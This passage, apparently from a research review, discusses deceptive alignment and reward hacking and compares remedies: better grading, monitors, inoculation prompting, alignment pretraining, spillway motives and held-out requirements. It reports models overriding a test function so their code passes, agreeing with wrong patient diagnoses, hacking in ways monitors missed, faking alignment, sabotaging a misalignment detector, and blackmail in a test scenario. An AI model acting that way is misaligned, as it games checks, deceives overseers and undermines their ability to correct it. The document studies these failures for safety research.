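The difference in available concepts is also the basis of a positive argument that the intended goal is likely:

1. Pretraining on human writing teaches a model concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before it receives any reward.
2. Connecting behaviour to a concept the model already has takes much less change than building a new one.
3. The first examples and rewards mostly favour honest and helpful behaviour, so they connect the model's behaviour to those concepts.
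4. By the time the model could plan a long deception, it already has roughly the intended goal and therefore no reason to deceive.

In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton assumes that powerful models will be pretrained and then learn to follow directions within ethical limits. This reverses the order in Hubinger's account, where the model understands its training while its own goals are still crude. Wheaton lists four properties that the usual story of deception requires, starting with goal-directed behaviour, and puts the probability of deception below 1%.

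Carlsmith's estimate of how many parameters a concept needs supports the first two steps. If a trillion-parameter model uses at most 1% of its capacity to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each takes at most a million parameters, and those parameters are in place before reward training begins. The way assistants generalise is further evidence. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points out that models fine-tuned to follow instructions in English also follow them in other languages. That would be a strange coincidence if training had picked an arbitrary rule that fit the English examples.

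Step 3 is weaker because the same examples and rewards also fit the concept of what a reviewer will approve of, which is the alternative to honesty in the vault example.

Good behaviour in ordinary cases also doesn't settle what the model has learned. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, also from the supplement by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that a model with stranger motives would be just as helpful most of the time, so people should look at unusual cases. Its examples include blackmail by Claude Opus 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, in a test scenario designed to put the model under pressure. The blackmail is good evidence that the model's helpfulness had limits, but the model could have acted from a lasting goal of its own or from a habit of imitating characters in similar stories.

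### What the experiments of 2025 and 2026 changed

The claim that little training is needed to connect a model's existing concepts to its behaviour now has much better support. A little fine-tuning on insecure code brought out a malicious character, and even less fine-tuning removed it. These results are less reassuring about which concepts training will connect to behaviour.

The idea that training picks almost at random from a huge space of alien goals looks weaker. Most of the failures researchers found in language models involved things people can easily name, such as a reckless speaker or the preferences of a grader. Brown and Young's maze agents pursued colours and shapes that had earned them reward, and nothing resembling the hydrogen example turned up. Researchers can miss a goal they have no name for, so this doesn't prove such goals are absent. But the table's case of one simple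 rival goal now seems closer to the real situation than a case with a thousand equal rivals.

Later evidence supports Hubinger's premise that models will come to understand their own training. In 2022 Hubinger thought language models did not yet know they were in training, but o3 and Claude Opus 4.8 have since shown signs that they are aware of their graders.

Hubinger also thought a model was unlikely to care about the reward signal itself, because that signal is hard to specify in terms of the things a model knows about. This claim has held up less well. The late checkpoint of o3 followed what it believed its grader wanted, though Olmo 3 showed no such effect. The o3 result also weakens the hope that the extra computation needed to reason about a grader will be enough to keep models from doing so.

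The o3 result also counts against the last step of the argument from human concepts, that a goal learned early stays in place. The model had learned about honesty in pretraining, but further rewards still made its honesty depend more on the grader. However, the model had received no safety training, so the result doesn't show what happens when developers reinforce the intended goal throughout training.

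The new evidence gives the least support to the premise that training gives the model a long-term goal of its own, which is what separates a schemer from a reward-seeker. Every o3 result is consistent with a model whose only goal is a high score on the present task. Such a model has also not learned the intended goal, but a grader that rewards the wrong answers is enough to explain this, without Hubinger's and Carlsmith's arguments about long-term goals.

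## Ways to make the intended solution the likelier one

If flawed grading explains most of the failures found so far, better grading should prevent them. Developers have tried improving the grading, as well as changing the training prompts, the text a model is trained on before reward training, and the tests it is given afterwards. Each remedy changes one cause and few of the others, so its results also show how much that cause matters.

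### Repairing the reward

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compares remedies on a coding task with a loophole. The model, Qwen3-4B, earns 0.5 points for code that compiles and 3 more if the code passes a function called run_tests. The model can define its own run_tests, which replaces the real one. No prompt or earlier fine-tuning encouraged this hack, yet hacks came to outnumber correct solutions in all ten training runs that had no safeguard.

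The policy-gradient formula suggests that raising the average reward for honest attempts can make hacking less likely, even if the loophole stays open. A successful hack earns 3.5 points, while honest attempts earn 0.5 + 3s on average, where s is the share of problems the model solves. At the start s was about 20%, which put the hack 2.4 points ahead. Wong and colleagues mixed in easier problems, which raised s to 49% and cut the lead to about 1.5 points. Hacking took over in six of ten runs instead of all ten, and it started about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the easier runs changed little, so the easier problems seem to have done more than delay the hack. Perhaps the model rarely tried it once its honest attempts often succeeded.

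Another remedy is a monitor that subtracts 3 points when it detects a hack. Suppose it errs at random, missing 10% of hacks and flagging 10% of honest answers. A hack then earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average. An honest model that solves 35% of the problems earns more, at 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. If the honest model solved only 20%, it would earn the same as a model that hacks.

In the experiments, simulated monitors that made random errors 10% or 30% of the time did at least as well as real monitors that were as accurate or more accurate before training. Real monitors, like the flawed grader of the 1,000 tasks, make mistakes that follow patterns, and in most runs the model learned to hack in ways the monitors missed.

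In a second task, the model answered medical questions after the patient suggested a diagnosis that was wrong half the time. The reward was 1 for the doctor's diagnosis and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who was wrong. Always agreeing therefore averages 0.75, so a model has to be right roughly three quarters of the time before independent diagnosis earns a higher reward. The model learned to agree with patients. Wong and colleagues then made the monitor more sensitive, used a stronger model as the monitor and added easier questions. Agreement with wrong suggestions fell by 23 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole.

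Designers can also add rewards for intermediate steps, so that an honest attempt gets some reward even if it fails. This should reduce the advantage of hacking, but Wong and colleagues got no clear result when they tried more frequent rewards. According to *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model reduces hacking, but mostly because it also prevents useful learning. Accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's.

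### How hacking spread in Anthropic's study

In November 2025 Anthropic and Redwood Research published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to hack. According to *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary on the study, the researchers first taught a pretrained model about ways to hack, through invented documents or hints in its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's real training runs.

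When the model learned to hack, it also began to misbehave in other ways. It reasoned about malicious goals, cooperated with people who had harmful aims, and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers used it as a coding agent on the study's own code, it tried to sabotage their work by writing a deliberately weak tool for detecting its misalignment. Fine-tuning on insecure code has a similar effect, but here the effect came from rewards on tasks that a company had used in practice.

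The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training, which rewards responses people prefer, on prompts that resembled normal conversations. Afterwards the model behaved well in conversations but remained misaligned on agentic tasks, where it still sabotaged the research. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have concluded that the training had worked.

Three other measures reduced the wider misalignment. The first was to make sure that no hack succeeded in the training environments. When hacks worked only about half the time, the misalignment was roughly half as strong. The second was to make the safety training more varied. The third was to change the prompt to present hacking as acceptable, which brought misalignment close to its original level even though the model still learned to hack.

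Deleting the hacking examples from the data and training on the rest did not help. This fits the experiment in which GPT-4o-mini learned to hack from honest solutions, since the remaining examples can still contain the reasoning that led to the hacks.

Some evidence from OpenAI suggests that varied safety training works. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Its behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the fields used in training, and the gains persisted when testers pressured it to misbehave.

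Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the central finding with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and told it about two ways to cheat. Misalignment rose as the model learned to hack, but it did not rise in runs where the model never learned to. Both studies told the model about hacks in advance, so they show what can follow from hacking but not how often a model would discover hacks unaided.

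### Inoculation prompting

Adding a sentence to the prompt that permits hacking doesn't change which attempts earn reward. If it prevents the wider misalignment, the cause must lie partly in what the training implies about the assistant. A model that hacks against its instructions is learning to be an assistant that cheats, but it may only be learning to follow instructions if the prompt permits the hack. This would also explain why training on insecure code didn't cause wider misalignment when users requested the code for teaching.

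Two teams introduced this technique in October 2025 under the name inoculation prompting. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with answers written in Spanish and in all capital letters. Normally the model learned both habits. When they added the line "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt but left it out of the test prompts, the model answered in English, often in capitals.

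Tan and colleagues suggest that the line works by making the Spanish less surprising to the model. This deliberately uses gradient starvation, with the prompt as the strong feature. If the model would answer in Spanish with probability 0.001, training pushes it towards Spanish with a relative strength of 0.999. If the extra line raises that probability to 0.99, the strength of the push falls to 0.01, so training does little to change the model's behaviour under other prompts.

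Tan and colleagues also used the method against emergent misalignment. During training, they told the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant. This nearly eliminated the broad misalignment that training on each of three datasets otherwise caused, and the model still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset, such as writing insecure code. However, a test prompt that merely told the model it wrote insecure code could still bring out the broad misalignment.

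Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the technique on a proxy feature. They trained a model to rate restaurant reviews, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a high rating and every other review had a low one, and tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. When the training prompt told the model to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambiance, the model kept most of the accuracy it would otherwise have lost. Prompts that named a different feature, such as food or shoe size, did much worse, so the meaning of the prompt mattered.

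Small changes in wording mattered too. In a test where a model learned to agree with users' sums, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. The more strongly a prompt produced the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it usually protected against that behaviour, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. This agrees with the explanation from surprise, and developers can use it to choose a prompt before training.

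Reinforcement learning is a harder test, because the prompt also affects the attempts that the model learns from. Khalifa and colleagues got a clear result on Countdown-Code, where two Qwen models hacked in nearly every attempt with the extra sentence in the prompt and almost never without it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, inoculation reduced hacking only partially and inconsistently. Jose and Stastny found that inoculated models were about as well aligned as models that had never learned to hack, but they cite a replication by the UK AI Security Institute that found no measurable benefit.

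Part of the difficulty is that more than one rule again fits the training. If every prompt permits hacking, "hack when permitted" and "always hack" earn the same reward. Anders, in *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, notes that the second rule takes less computation because the model can ignore the prompt, so a long training run may favour it. The model may instead tie its behaviour to whatever prompt it saw in training. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work by Riché and Warncke that attributes part of the benefit to this effect. The poor results with irrelevant prompts suggest that it isn't the whole explanation, at least in fine-tuning.

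According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Anthropic's risk reports describe using the technique to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Anders observes that Opus 4.6 still hacks on impossible tasks, and sometimes on possible ones. The researcher Oliver Habryka, quoted in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, raises the more basic objection that developers can call hacking harmless in a practice exercise but can't sensibly permit it on a task where the result matters. Inoculation can keep a model from learning something worse from a hack, but the task is still left undone.

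### Recontextualisation

A prompt that permits hacking also encourages the model to hack sooner and more often during training. Recontextualisation avoids this by using two prompts. The model writes its attempts under a prompt that does not invite hacking, or even forbids it, and is then trained on them as if they were answers to a prompt that permits hacking. Wichers and colleagues proposed a similar procedure for reinforcement learning, with ordinary prompts for the attempts and inoculation prompts for the update.

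Any hacks that still occur then look like obedience, while honest attempts show the model staying honest despite permission to cheat. This reverses the swap in the experiment with GPT-4o-mini. A drawback is that the model now learns from attempts it made under a different prompt from the one used in training, which makes the policy-gradient calculation less exact and can make training less stable.

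### Pretraining on text about well-behaved AI

Besides using prompts during reward training, developers can change what the model learns beforehand. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the training text was invented documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

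The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions for an AI assistant, such as making its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, matching documents | Misaligned choices, no matching documents |
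|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Since each question had two options, the ordinary model's 45% was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The extra text about well-behaved AI therefore mostly taught the model a clear preference rather than correcting a bad one. The improvement on the textbook questions shows that the model hadn't just memorised the right choice in particular situations.

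The difference persisted after both models received identical fine-tuning. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. However, its average score on seven tests of general ability was 4 points lower. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well and reduced the average score by about half as much.

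After fine-tuning, the model trained on extra text about badly behaved AI also made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. This doesn't fit the simple idea that models copy the AI systems described in their training text. Some of the benefit may come from familiarity with these situations, which could make later safety training more effective.

Tice and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the stage where o3's reward-seeking grew, and they trained only one model of each kind. Their documents did not protect against emergent misalignment. According to Jose and Stastny, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that similar gains often disappeared in more realistic tests or after training in reasoning.

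Jose and Stastny tried to inoculate a model with documents instead of a prompt. They wrote roughly 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults in training environments. After training on them, the model described hacking favourably, defended that view in debate and approved of its own hacks. But after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than a model not trained on the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

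Documents could still shape what the model learned from hacking when they introduced a new association. In a second experiment, the documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After the model learned to hack, it judged actions this way far more often when answering ethical questions. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can add a link between two traits more easily than they can break one established in pretraining, such as the link between cheating and malice. Their evidence comes from one model and about 200 million tokens of documents, a tiny fraction of a full pretraining run.

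Developers can sometimes use earlier training to influence which values a model learns from fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic trained models on documents discussing the principles they were supposed to follow, before any alignment fine-tuning. Two models given identical fine-tuning then adopted different values, depending on which principles their documents discussed. This is direct evidence of path dependence.

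### A spillway for reward hacking

Redwood Research's spillway proposal, named after the channel that carries excess water safely past a dam, assumes that some hacking will survive every other remedy. Anders proposes giving the model a harmless motive for hacking, so that when training rewards a hack, it strengthens that motive instead of a dangerous one. The motive is a wish to score well on the current task, by whatever criteria the developers describe. It should be like a student's wish for good grades and involve no interest in power or in future tasks.

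The plan has three stages:

1. Before reinforcement learning, documents and examples teach the model this motive and explain why it has it.
2. During reinforcement learning, the model hacks when it can't succeed honestly. Because the wish for a high score already accounts for the hack, the update should strengthen that wish more than any other motive.
3. In use, the developers tell the model that it will receive full marks whatever it does. A hack then gains it nothing, and its remaining motives, which the developers hope are good ones, decide how it acts.

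This deliberately creates a kind of reward-seeker, so it makes sense only if training would otherwise produce something worse. Anders acknowledges that the desire for reward could displace good motives during training, leaving nothing to guide the model once it has full marks. The model could also become less useful if it learned to try hard only for a score. And promising full marks would not stop habitual cheating that doesn't come from wanting a score, such as always exiting a program before the tests run.

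*Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* reports the first experiments. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on coding problems in which one test was always wrong, so only hacks earned a reward. Before this, they trained some copies on documents about an invented assistant with a spillway motive, and some of those also on 200 examples of that assistant reasoning and hacking. For comparison, other copies received only an inoculation prompt during reinforcement learning.

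| Method | Hacking in tests afterwards |
|---|---|
| Spillway documents only | about 100% |
| Spillway documents and examples | about 10% |
| Inoculation prompt, general permission to hack | about 50% |
| Inoculation prompt, describing the exact hack | about 0% |

The specific prompt did best, though a developer who can describe a hack that precisely could usually remove the loophole instead. The spillway beat the general prompt, but it had extra training beforehand, and its examples contained the same type of hack that the model later used. Before reinforcement learning began, the model was already hacking in about 40% of attempts under the training prompt, so it had less left to learn.

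Readers of the post pointed out that the model may not have acquired the motive. It was trained with a prompt that did not promise full marks and tested with a different one, so it may have learned to hack only under the training prompt. Testing it with other small changes to the prompt would help distinguish the two explanations. The researchers also found that the model hacked on easy problems with correct tests, where an honest solution would have earned full marks. A motive to score highly would not, by itself, explain that.

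### Requirements held out from training

All these remedies must be tested, and a model can pass a test that resembles its training without having learned the intended solution. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes holding back whole requirements from training, as well as individual examples. For instance, a designer might train a self-driving car to imitate human drivers and stop fully at stop signs, then test whether it also avoids rare hazards.

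Their framework, called Aligned-PAC learning, describes each requirement by a loss ℓ, a distribution D of cases and a threshold τ for the highest acceptable average loss. The designers draw requirements at random from a larger population T, train on some and hold back others. The aim is to find a policy h that minimises

probability over T that (average of ℓ(h, x) over D) > τ

The thresholds prevent a good result on one requirement from making up for a failure on another. With a single average loss, slightly better imitation on wide, empty roads could outweigh a much worse response to rare hazards, because the car drives on empty roads far more often. With thresholds, once the car imitates people well enough, further improvement doesn't count, and the car still fails the hazard requirement.

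Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how much testing a finished model needs. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and a serious violation exceeds its threshold by more than γ. The designers draw n new requirements and test each on k new cases, with

n = 2 ln(1/δ) / ε and k = ln 2 / (2γ²), both rounded up

A model that seriously violates more than a fraction ε of the population of requirements then has a probability of at most δ of passing every test. For ε = 0.05, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, this takes 120 requirements with 35 cases each, or 4,200 cases in total. To detect a model that seriously violates one requirement in a thousand, the designers would need about 6,000 requirements. If they use the results to improve the model or choose between models, they need new requirements for the next test.

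Another theorem covers a training procedure that repeatedly shifts weight towards the requirements the model fails, trains again and combines the resulting models. If some policy satisfies every requirement by some margin, and gradient descent comes close enough to the best result at each weighting, the combined model satisfies all the training requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a model must be trained on before it also satisfies those it has never seen, which is the "odd" and "prime" problem with requirements in place of examples.

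The guarantees also depend on the population of requirements, because testing on held-out requirements will not reveal a flaw that all the requirements share. If the same kind of reviewer judges every requirement and accepts the same persuasive errors, a model that has learned to please that reviewer can pass all 120.
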